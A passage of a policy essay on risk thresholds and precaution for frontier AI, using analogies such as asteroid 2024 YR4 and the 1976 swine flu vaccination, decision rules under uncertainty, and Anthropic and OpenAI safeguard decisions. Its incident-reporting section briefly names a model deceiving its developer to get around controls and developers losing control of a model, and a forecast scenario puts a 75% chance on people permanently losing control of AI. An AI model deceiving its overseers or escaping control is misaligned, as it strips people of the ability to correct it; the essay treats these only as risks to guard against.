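The proposed floor is a pace of at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues test it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their reading of Anthropic's version of the index, the best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. That is about 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, so Mythos Preview fell short of the floor.

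The floor of five times the trend would miss some large accelerations. A year of progress at four times the trend would put AI three years ahead of the trend without reaching the floor. The researchers chose the higher speed because all three companies could accept it, but a minimum that everyone accepts may be too weak to be useful. An additional limit on how far progress can exceed the trend over a year would catch slower, longer accelerations.

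The trend is also uncertain because it comes from only two earlier Claude models. The method compares finished models, so a company would learn that progress had accelerated only after the acceleration had produced a new model. The baseline would at least be fixed, which helps because a steady acceleration might never look unusual if the company kept updating the trend to include recent progress.

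### Baselines that move and words that stretch

Thresholds for marginal risk have the moving-baseline problem described earlier. Suppose a company may release any model that raises the risk by no more than 20% over its previous model. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the risk is more than six times as high, although no release has broken the rule.

Some companies have used fixed baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A fixed baseline prevents the gradual drift, but it can require a company to guard information that people could now get from a rival's model. A company could report both comparisons and let the fixed one set the threshold. Koessler and colleagues warn against including in the baseline the risk from models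 that competitors are expected to release. Each company could then justify reckless behaviour by predicting that the others will be reckless.

The wording of thresholds is as much of a problem as the baselines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria taken from other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, and most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development.

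These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with a vague policy could still behave carefully. The scoring also involved judgement. But a policy that combined the best practice from each of the 12 companies would have scored 54%, so unrealistic standards cannot fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

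Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons shows how loose wording leaves room for interpretation. It refers to a model that can "significantly help" certain attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this language covered "many models already" available. It argued that the literal reading did not match the risks it meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but an outsider can't tell whether a company is correcting a badly written threshold or trying to avoid the consequences of reaching a good one.

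Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often set thresholds without the safety margins that regulatory guidance calls for. Some companies also treat a threshold as a point at which to stop, while others treat it as one of a series of levels, each requiring more safeguards. Two companies could therefore publish identical thresholds and respond to the same test result very differently.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

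Astronomers have set responses for different levels of concern about an asteroid, and they agreed on most of these responses before they had a serious case. On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. It was about 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. The international guidelines for such objects have three main thresholds.

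| Response | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asteroid warning network notifies governments | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Space agencies start to plan possible missions | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| Threatened countries start to prepare on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

By late January 2025, the estimated chance of impact was above 1%, and the warning network issued its notification on 29 January. More telescopes followed the asteroid, and astronomers got time on the James Webb Space Telescope to help determine whether it met the 50-metre size threshold. The space agencies' planning group discussed the case but did not recommend a mission. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest it had ever given for an object of that size. New observations then lowered it to about 0.004% by 24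 February.

The estimate never reached the 10% threshold for preparations on the ground, so no country began to plan evacuations. Responding to the alarm took mainly telescope time and meetings, which were justified when the possible loss was a city. The alarm also prompted astronomers to make the observations that ended it.

Simple geometry explains why the estimated chance of impact can rise alarmingly before it falls. Astronomers can't predict an asteroid's exact path, so they calculate a range of places where it could be when it crosses Earth's orbit. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide. If the range is 1.27 million kilometres long, includes Earth, and every position in it is equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shrink the range to 420,000 kilometres and it still includes Earth, the chance rises to about 3%. Once the range no longer includes Earth,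 the chance falls close to zero.

Good forecasts of other dangers behave similarly. If forecasters' estimates are accurate on average, at most a third of the dangers they put at 1% can later rise to 3%, because otherwise the final chances would average more than 1%. Even among the dangers that reach 3%, 97 out of 100 will be false alarms. Officials who explain this in advance can raise an alert without implying that the worst is likely, and lower it without seeming to have made a mistake.

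AI developers can't simply copy the asteroid thresholds. Astronomers had almost eight years before the possible impact, so they lost little by waiting for better data. The asteroid also followed fixed physical laws, and each observation narrowed the range of possible paths. A new AI test may leave experts as divided as before, and the model may change in the meantime. So an AI developer would do better to tie each stage of escalation to a specific observation, such as success in a laboratory trial, than to wait for its estimate to pass a certain percentage.

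### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

American health officials had much less time in 1976. In January and February, a new strain of swine influenza infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

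The decision was more defensible than its reputation. If a pandemic would have cost the country $10 billion and vaccination would have prevented half of that, the threshold would have been $135 million divided by $5 billion, or 2.7%. A careful official in March could have put the chance of a pandemic above that, since a new strain was spreading among young soldiers, and the vaccine would take months to make.

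The mistake was to decide in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone. Russell Alexander, a member of the committee that advised the government on vaccines, asked what new evidence would persuade his colleagues to stockpile the vaccine rather than administer it. The government never specified any. Over the following months, the disease did not spread beyond the base, and the southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak. Insurers refused that summer to cover the manufacturers, but Congress passed a law that made the government liable, and vaccination began on 1 October.

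More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal. The pandemic never came, and later studies estimated that the vaccine caused about 1 additional case of the syndrome per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases in all.

A review in September could have used the same cost-loss rule with new figures, leaving out the money already spent on making the vaccine because the government could not recover it. If the chance of a pandemic had fallen to 1 in 1,000, and a pandemic would have killed about 70,000 Americans, as the 1957 influenza did, the expected toll would have been about 70 deaths. Officials could have compared that toll with the possible side effects of vaccinating tens of millions of healthy people. They did not yet know about the paralysis,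 but they knew that rare side effects might appear in a programme of that size.

The serious argument against stockpiling was that waiting for the first new outbreak might lead to many deaths. Influenza can cross a country in weeks, and officials feared it would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. The main difficulty with staged responses to fast-moving dangers is that the last stage can come too late. But the government could have kept most of the speed and avoided most of the side effects by keeping the doses at clinics, training the staff and setting a date in September for a fresh decision.

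AI developers also have to choose when to take a step they cannot reverse. A company can give a model to a few hundred vetted customers and look at the results before deciding whether to let in more, but it cannot recall the model's weights once it has published them.

### Incidents that need a response before anyone is hurt

Thresholds also matter after release, when a developer must decide whether to report an incident. Gomez and colleagues argue that most current legal triggers come too late for the most dangerous incidents. They say that California's SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and that the EU's AI Act also requires actual harm in most cases. The one clear exception they found in SB 53 is for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

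A developer that detects a theft of weights, or a conversation in which its model helps with a weapon, usually can't see what happens next. Suppose a criminal group steals the weights of a model that can help with biological weapons. The next visible event could be an attack. If the developer has to report the theft only after harm is observed, police may not hear of it while they could still recover the weights or watch for suspicious purchases.

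The cost-loss rule supports early reporting. Suppose the theft raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If reporting it costs $1 million and prevents a tenth of the expected loss, reporting is worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds $1 million divided by $10 billion, or 1 in 10,000. The new chance is above that threshold, so the developer should report the theft at once, although an attack remains very unlikely.

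Gomez and colleagues propose three triggers for immediate escalation, regardless of confirmed harm:

- a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone takes a model's weights out of the developer's control
- the developer loses control of a model

One precedent for escalation thresholds is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza. By the time there are many cases, it may be too late to contain the disease.

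They justify early triggers by three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and any single organisation may be unable to see both the danger and the resulting harm. The probability condition is too strict. In the stolen-weights example, an attack had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, yet a report was clearly worth making. A rule that required a high probability would miss many of the incidents these triggers are meant to catch.

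The trigger for weapons assistance needs a narrower definition than the one for theft. Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, one of which gives real help with a weapon. A filter that catches 90% of such conversations and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, more than a government could investigate. A laboratory can confirm a case of smallpox before a country reports it. Developers need a similar step, such as having specialists review flagged conversations within a day, so that they report only those that gave substantial help.

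Gomez and colleagues tested their full set of criteria on ten incidents. A state's AI-assisted espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation, but the criteria screened out an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers had included as a near miss. An incident is checked against the immediate triggers only after AI is found to have been a causal factor, and investigators may not know that in the first days after an arrest. For incidents that involve weapons, filing a provisional report while the question is still open would be safer than waiting for the answer.

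Another of their criteria groups incidents with the same cause, as European rules already require banks to do with computer failures. If twenty users each got a small piece of dangerous information with the same trick, no single conversation would seem worth reporting. Together, the conversations would show that a safeguard had failed, and the developer could fix it before anyone assembled the pieces.

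## What does precaution require when no probability can be trusted?

A threshold such as a 1% chance of impact helps only if somebody can estimate the chance. Governments often have to decide about AI before anyone can do this reliably. They then face the evidence dilemma again, in which acting early may produce a useless or harmful rule and waiting may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues say this dilemma arises partly because AI models improve within months while major laws take years.

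An early measure can become outdated. Some governments, for example, place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, the calculation used to build a model. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by letting them calculate for longer when they answer. Bengio and colleagues note that this may weaken such rules, because a model below the limit can now do more than the rules' writers expected.

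### From "no excuse for delay" to "prove that it is safe"

The precautionary principle is a family of views, originally from environmental policy, about acting on a danger before the evidence is complete. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) summarises its weakest common form as the view that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Governments agreed to similar wording in the Rio Declaration of 1992, for threats of serious or irreversible damage. This version doesn't oblige anyone to act, and "cost-effective" leaves open how much to spend.

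The European Commission set out a more demanding version of the precautionary principle in 2000. According to *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), it applies when the harm is uncertain, the harm would be serious or irreversible, and inaction carries a greater risk than proportionate preventive measures. The last condition is awkward because an official has to compare two risks after establishing that the size of at least one is unknown.

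The strongest versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Scientists, lawyers and campaigners took this position in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. If a law applied it literally to AI, a developer would have to prove that its model could not help anyone build a weapon. No developer could prove this, since even 3 million clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in a million. The law would therefore have to specify how much proof was enough, which amounts to setting an acceptable probability.

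Weaker versions of the precautionary principle run into a similar problem if they apply only above some probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes this objection in the debate over whether AI systems could suffer. People who cannot tell whether the probability is above the threshold cannot be confident they are applying the principle correctly. The same objection applies when the uncertainty is about whether a model might help with a weapon.

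Precaution can require less when the evidence is weak. Jonathan Birch and colleagues proposed in 2021 that if an animal has a realistic possibility of being sentient, people should take this into account in decisions that affect it. Their work informed a British law of 2022. Considering a danger that turns out not to exist does little harm, so a duty to consider it can rest on much weaker evidence than a ban.

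### Sunstein's objection and two replies

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every available choice. A government that bans nuclear power to prevent accidents may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people. A drug regulator that waits for proof of safety may let patients die whom the drug would have saved. An AI model that could help an attacker with virology could also help a laboratory make a vaccine sooner. If any possible serious harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both releasing the model and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice only some of the risks, usually the new or vivid ones.

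The objection defeats the strong version as a general rule. It is much weaker against narrower versions, and Sunstein himself has defended special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody knows.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out conditions under which it is reasonable to prepare for the worst case. He took three of them from John Rawls and added that the outcomes considered must be realistic. The table applies these conditions to two possible measures against AI-assisted biological attacks.

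| Gardiner's condition | Giving detailed virology help only to vetted customers | Stopping all work on stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Met, since even the middle half of one panel's forecasts differed by a factor of 200 | Met |
| People care little about what they could gain by taking the risk | Probably met, since few anonymous users need this help | Not met for patients waiting for a treatment |
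| The other choices could lead to an outcome people can hardly accept | Met, since the outcome could be an epidemic | Met |
| The outcomes are realistic | Probably met, since models already match specialists on some written tests | Disputed |

The last entry is disputed because supporters of a complete halt mostly rely on the possibility of human extinction. The Irish Times quotes Bengio and colleagues as saying that experts disagree about whether this is plausible. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a narrow restriction much better than a complete halt. People can still disagree about whether the conditions are met, because calling an outcome "realistic" is itself a rough judgement of probability.

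The philosopher Daniel Steel answers Sunstein more directly. On Steel's account, a version of the precautionary principle specifies how bad a harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what to do about it. A precaution must then be consistent, meaning that the version that recommends it must not also recommend against it.

Suppose a government adopts a rule to restrict any activity that could kill a million people by a scientifically plausible mechanism. The rule might apply to a model that coaches people in virology. But it might also apply to a ban on all AI in biology, if the ban could plausibly delay a vaccine in the next pandemic. In that case the government can't use the rule to justify the ban. It can still use the rule to justify vetting customers, because vaccine researchers would keep their access. Steel's idea of proportionality also includes efficiency, so if the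 rule justifies several precautions, the government should prefer the cheaper ones.

This solves the problem of paralysis, at least where some precaution has no catastrophic side effects, but it doesn't determine how much a government should pay for that precaution.

### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 (in billions of dollars, for example), and a precaution that costs *c* would reduce this to 100. If the disaster happens, the total loss is *c* + 100 with the precaution and 1,000 without it. If it doesn't happen, the loss is *c* with the precaution and nothing without it.

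Someone who trusts an estimate *p* of the chance of disaster can compare expected losses, as in the cost-loss rule. Someone without a trusted estimate could choose the option with the least bad worst case, or the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much more a choice cost than the best choice would have. The table assumes that the cost of the precaution, *c*, is below 900, since a more expensive precaution would never be worth taking.

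| Rule | Precaution | No precaution | Take the precaution if | When *c* is 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | *c* + 100 | 1,000 | *c* is below 900 | Take it (700 against 1,000) |
| Least maximum regret | *c* | 900 − *c* | *c* is below 450 | Don't take it (600 against 300) |
| Lowest expected loss | *c* + 100*p* | 1,000*p* | *p* is above *c*/900 | Take it only if *p* is above 67% |

When the precaution costs 600, the two rules that don't use a probability give different answers. A government that pays and sees no disaster has wasted 600. One that refuses and suffers the disaster loses 1,000 instead of 700, a regret of 300. Refusing therefore keeps the largest possible regret smaller. The worst-case rule compares only the largest total losses, 700 with the precaution and 1,000 without it, so it favors paying.

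Using either rule amounts to assuming a probability. In this example, the worst-case rule gives the same answer as an expected-loss calculation with a 100% chance of disaster, and the regret rule gives the same answer as one with a 50% chance. If the true chance is 1%, the precaution is worth at most 9, so the regret rule would allow a price up to 50 times too high, and the worst-case rule up to 100 times too high. An official who adopts one of these rules because no estimate is reliable therefore acts as if the chance of disaster were 50% or 100%, which hardly any forecaster would accept as an estimate for next year.

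The worst-case rule has another weakness when a cheaper precaution is available. Suppose the full precaution still costs 600, but a partial one costs 100 and reduces the loss from a disaster to 650. The worst case is 750 with the partial precaution and 700 with the full one, so the worst-case rule still chooses the full one. That means spending an extra 500 for certain to end up 50 better off if the disaster happens. The regret rule now chooses the partial precaution, whose greatest regret is 100. This is the more sensible choice unless a loss of 750 would be ruinous and a loss of 700 would not.

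A better approach for most AI decisions is to use what is known about the probability, even if that is only a range. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a rule that compares each option's expected loss under the least favourable probability in the range. If the credible chance of disaster is between 0.1% and 5%, a precaution is worth taking under the rule if it costs up to 45, which is 5% of 900. The rule is still cautious, but it doesn't treat disaster as certain. People will disagree about the top of the range, but that is a more useful argument than one about whether to consider probabilities at all.

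All of these rules also require a list of possible outcomes, and Carpenter and colleagues point out that nobody can complete such a list for AI. A worst-case rule therefore protects people only from the worst outcome someone has thought of.

An influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reports that planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. An official review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. The paper contrasts planning around predicted threats with a "monitor-and-adapt" approach, which the Dutch use for floods. Planners who take this approach expect to change course, so they need to avoid steps that would prevent it.

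### Steps that nobody can reverse

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that the chance to learn more is a reason to put off an irreversible step. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Their work dealt with decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but it can't restore the valley after building the dam.

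Publishing a model's weights has the same asymmetry. Suppose that publishing now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that the weights bring a further benefit of 100, and a 20% chance that attackers use them to cause 300 in harm. The average result of publishing now is

10 + 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 30

This is positive, so a simple comparison favours publication. But suppose the developer can wait a year, during which tests will show for certain whether the weights are dangerous. A developer who waits gives up the first year's 10, publishes only if the weights are safe, and gets an average of 0.8 × 100 = 80. That is 50 more than publishing now, so waiting is better even for a developer who is not averse to risk.

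The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In this example it is 60, because waiting a year is worth 80 with the information from the tests and only 20 without it. Publishing immediately is worth 30, so a delay without any learning would be worse. If the tests never raise a false alarm, they need to detect at least one in six dangerous models for waiting to be as good as publishing immediately. A developer that asks for a delay, or a government that imposes one, should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn and by when.

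Partial commitment is usually possible. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible. For example, a developer that offers a model only through its own servers gains much of the benefit of publishing it and can still withdraw it.

Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that policy costs may be hard to recover, for instance when money is invested in equipment that has only one use. A law that creates a large agency or drives researchers abroad may also be hard to reverse. An early AI rule is therefore easier to justify if it expires after a few years unless lawmakers renew it.

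### Learning by waiting and learning by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but might lead to disaster. At first, nobody knows whether a disaster will come. Each year without one makes it seem less likely, so people become more willing to use the technology. If a disaster does come, some industries will be unable to switch back. In the model, an industry should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the chance of disaster that year, the chance of being unable to switch back and the size of the damage.

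In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and if one is coming, the average wait is 20 years. If it happened, half of the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and yearly damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Bayes' rule applied to these figures lowers the 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best path in the example is to adopt slowly at first and then faster, reaching full adoption after about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year.

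If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In the model, faster growth can justify slower adoption despite its larger benefits, because a more capable technology also does more damage, and a short delay matters less compared with the gains still to come. This holds only when the damage in a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. For industries with smaller potential damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

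Acemoglu and Lensman also show that companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to let industries with little potential for harm adopt it freely, while barring the most dangerous uses until the risk looks low.

The 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as a timetable. The starting chance of 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, so the model depends on the kind of figure that precaution was supposed to do without. It also assumes that every quiet year is equally reassuring. But a quiet year with weak AI systems is little evidence about stronger ones, so the chance of disaster should fall more slowly than in the example and could rise.

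Another assumption in the model is that people learn at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the best policy depends on this assumption. Suppose full use of a technology brings a gain of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 25% chance that it is harmful and also does 4 in damage each period. Without learning, it would break even on average. The table gives the best policy in three cases, using Gans's model with both periods weighted equally.

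| How people find out about the harm | Can they stop using it? | Best policy in the first period | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by using it, with full use certain to reveal the harm | Yes | Full use | 0.75 |
| Only by using it, with half use revealing the harm half the time | No | Half use | 0.19 |
| In a laboratory, where tests reveal the harm half the time | No | No use | 0.38 |

If people can stop using a technology and can learn about it only by using it, they should start full use at once, because after one period they will know whether to continue. If they can't stop, they should start at half scale, which limits the damage they would be stuck with. If laboratory tests can provide the same information, they should wait for the results.

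Gans mainly has in mind harms with precedents, such as misinformation and job losses. The case for early use is good for these harms, because they show up in use and governments can often respond. The argument is much weaker for an AI-enabled epidemic, because people would learn about that harm from the epidemic itself. Developers can still learn from use how often people try to misuse a model and whether safeguards stop them. But they can learn this from a release they can withdraw, so it is no reason to publish the weights.

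### The cost of delay

A delay can also cause deaths. Suppose AI-assisted medicine would save 100,000 people a year. Delaying it by six months would lead to 50,000 deaths. If the delay is meant to prevent a disaster that would kill 10 million people, it must lower the chance of that disaster by more than half a percentage point to prevent more deaths than it causes. Delaying only one risky product would cause far fewer deaths, so the required reduction would be much smaller.

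Even the prospect of stricter rules can do harm by discouraging invention. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it seemed that legal liability might be extended. Some of the lost inventions might have been dangerous, but with a fall that large, others would probably have been useful.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates what customers would lose if a leading AI company slowed down for safety. Its scenario covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. These inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many experts would find the 75% far too high.

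Under Gan's main plan, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path and uses the computing power it gained in the meantime for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months of safety research, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

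Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In the scenario, the final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than a monthly limit of roughly 1% allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months of the company's entire computing power, or about 17 months in all. The company has at most 30 months, including a permitted delay of one year beyond the original 18 months. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the company can't meet both the limit and the deadline.

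Gan also separates the danger of using an existing model from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause stops only the second, because people continue to use the existing models. A government that orders a pause without any safety work may therefore get less protection than it expects, while the delay still harms patients and other users.

### When tiny chances of vast harm take over

Expected-loss calculations can fail in the opposite direction, by requiring unlimited spending to prevent very unlikely disasters. The economist Martin Weitzman raised this problem for climate change in 2009. He argued that limited data leave nobody sure how extreme climate outcomes might be, so their probability distribution has a fat tail. This means that very large losses become less likely only slowly as their size increases. If people also place unlimited value on avoiding total ruin, the expected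 benefit of preventing it can be infinite.

An example shows how a fat tail affects expected loss. Suppose a disaster that costs $1 billion has a 10% chance, and each disaster ten times as costly is ten times less likely. Every size then adds $100 million to the expected loss. Counting disasters up to $1 trillion gives a total of $400 million, and counting up to $1,000 trillion gives $700 million. Now suppose each larger disaster is only five times less likely. Every size then adds twice as much as the one before, and the total up to $1,000 trillion is $12.7 billion. About half of this comes from the largest disaster, the one analysts know least about.

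The economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's infinite result needs special assumptions about both the tail and the value of avoiding ruin. Real losses are finite, since a disaster can't kill more people than are alive. But when the tail is fat enough, the answer still depends heavily on the worst loss an analyst includes.

Philosophers call a purer form of the problem Pascal's mugging, a name that comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable tomorrow. Pascal thinks the chance of this is only 1 in a quadrillion. The stranger raises the promised reward until it is worth more than a quadrillion wallets, so by Pascal's own arithmetic he should hand his over.

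Someone could use the same reasoning to justify almost any AI policy. If 10²⁰ people might live in the future, a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in a trillion saves 100 million lives on average. No experiment could detect such a small reduction, and an opponent could claim that the measure raises the chance by the same amount.

One proposed limit is to ignore probabilities below a cut-off. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* reports that Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, along with emerging risks more than two years away. A cut-off keeps the list manageable, but which risks it excludes depends on how officials divide them up. A thousand independent threats, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 200,000, would all be left out, although together they have about a 0.5% chance of causing a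 disaster each year.

Another proposal is to cap the value of what is at stake. If a government treats all losses of a billion or more deaths as equally bad, a stranger cannot sway it by inventing larger numbers. But the government would also have no reason to spend anything to reduce a disaster from eight billion deaths to one billion.

A subtler approach is to assume that the larger a claim's stakes are, the less likely it is to be true. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a version of this for claims that one person can decide the fate of an enormous number of others. The approach works well for the stranger's promise, since anyone can promise anything. But it could also lead people to dismiss good evidence, such as an astronomer's measurements of an asteroid large enough to kill everyone.

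Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory has at least one of three awkward results. It sometimes requires giving up a very good and nearly certain outcome for a tiny chance of a vastly better one, it sometimes requires refusing an enormous gain because it comes with a slightly lower chance of success, or it allows inconsistent preferences, where someone prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C.

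Most practical decisions about AI don't require a solution to this puzzle. Experts who put the chance of a deadly epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% may be wrong, but governments and insurers deal with chances of that size all the time. A government can check whether a decision depends on the least likely and most extreme outcomes by redoing the calculation without them. In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, vetting the customers who want detailed virology help was worth its cost at any chance above 0.02%, without counting extinction or future generations. A proposal that is worthwhile only because of trillions of future lives needs much better evidence that it would work.

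## What follows when a company cannot rule a danger out?

Several AI companies have committed in advance to how they will respond to a dangerous capability, so that they don't have to agree on its probability in the weeks before a release. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes these promises as if-then commitments. Each one names a capability that the company needs a test for, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has that capability, the company must have a set of safeguards in place, and it delays the model until they are ready.

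A company that waits for the test result before choosing its response will already have spent heavily on the model, and strong safeguards can take years to develop. Karnofsky would therefore reserve if-then commitments for precautions that are expensive or slow to build, and for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Companies can adopt cheap precautions as soon as a risk seems somewhat plausible.

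Most tests in 2024 were much easier than the task they were meant to warn about. Karnofsky proposed that companies also prepare "limit evals", the hardest tests they could practically run. In one example, a model has to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still be little use to a real attacker, but the company would have no harder test to check this with. Karnofsky argues that the company should then assume the model may well be dangerous and act accordingly.

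### Acting without proof

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar rule. It required stronger safeguards for a model that had reached a capability threshold, and also for one that Anthropic had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. An ordinary if-then commitment leaves the old safeguards in place when a result is doubtful, but this rule required the stronger ones. It did not require Anthropic to prove that a model was safe before releasing it.

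When a company reports that it cannot rule out a danger, the chance of that danger can vary widely. Suppose 10 in 100 new models have a dangerous capability, and all ten pass a test for it. If 18 of the 90 harmless models also pass, a model that passes has a 36% chance of being dangerous. If models improve until 81 of the harmless ones pass, that chance falls to 11%, barely above the 10% before the test. The company would report that it cannot rule out the danger in both cases, and many readers would take this to mean the chance is fairly high.

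Anthropic and OpenAI have made four prominent decisions of this kind.

| Model | What the company wrote | Main response | Main cost it described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It "could not rule out the need" for stronger safeguards against weapons misuse | Filters for biological weapons, tighter security for the weights | "Moderate" extra computing, some harmless requests blocked |
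| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | It did not have "definitive evidence" of High capability in biology | Monitoring of all conversations, bans for misuse | Some harmless requests blocked |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | It "cannot rule out" High capability in cybersecurity | Monitoring, identity checks for frequent users of risky functions | Some requests sent to a weaker model |
| Astra, August 2026 | It "cannot rule out" Critical capability in cybersecurity | A pause in internal work that lacked stricter controls, then restricted access | Delays to development and release |

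### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was able to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, making or using weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some substitute tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. These results did not show that a student could make a weapon with its help. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic released it with the ordinary safeguards.

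Soon after it released Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to strengthen the safeguards on its next top model, because it expected to need them before long and wanted time to improve them. For Opus 4, it added classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at a low speed, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

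Anthropic gave no figure for the cost of Opus 4's protections. It said it might remove them if it later found the model did not need them. Instead, its 2026 policy commits it to at least this level of protection for any model that reaches its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could search the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) were mixed. The model beat most experts on multiple-choice questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, but scored below the median expert's 42% when it had to find errors in laboratory protocols without a list of answers. It correctly answered four of ten hard biology questions that required a thorough literature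 search, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Experts who tried a version trained not to refuse found that its mistakes could still set back a partly experienced person by months.

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model past it. This reasoning avoids the problem of moving baselines. A speaker quoted by Fortune (2025) said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous.

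OpenAI also had people without a biology background take quizzes on making two biological agents. With ChatGPT agent, the average score was 5.8 points higher on one quiz and 0.9 points lower on the other. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, and the participants used the product with its safeguards on. The results are therefore some reassurance about the product, but little evidence of how much the model could help someone who bypassed the safeguards.

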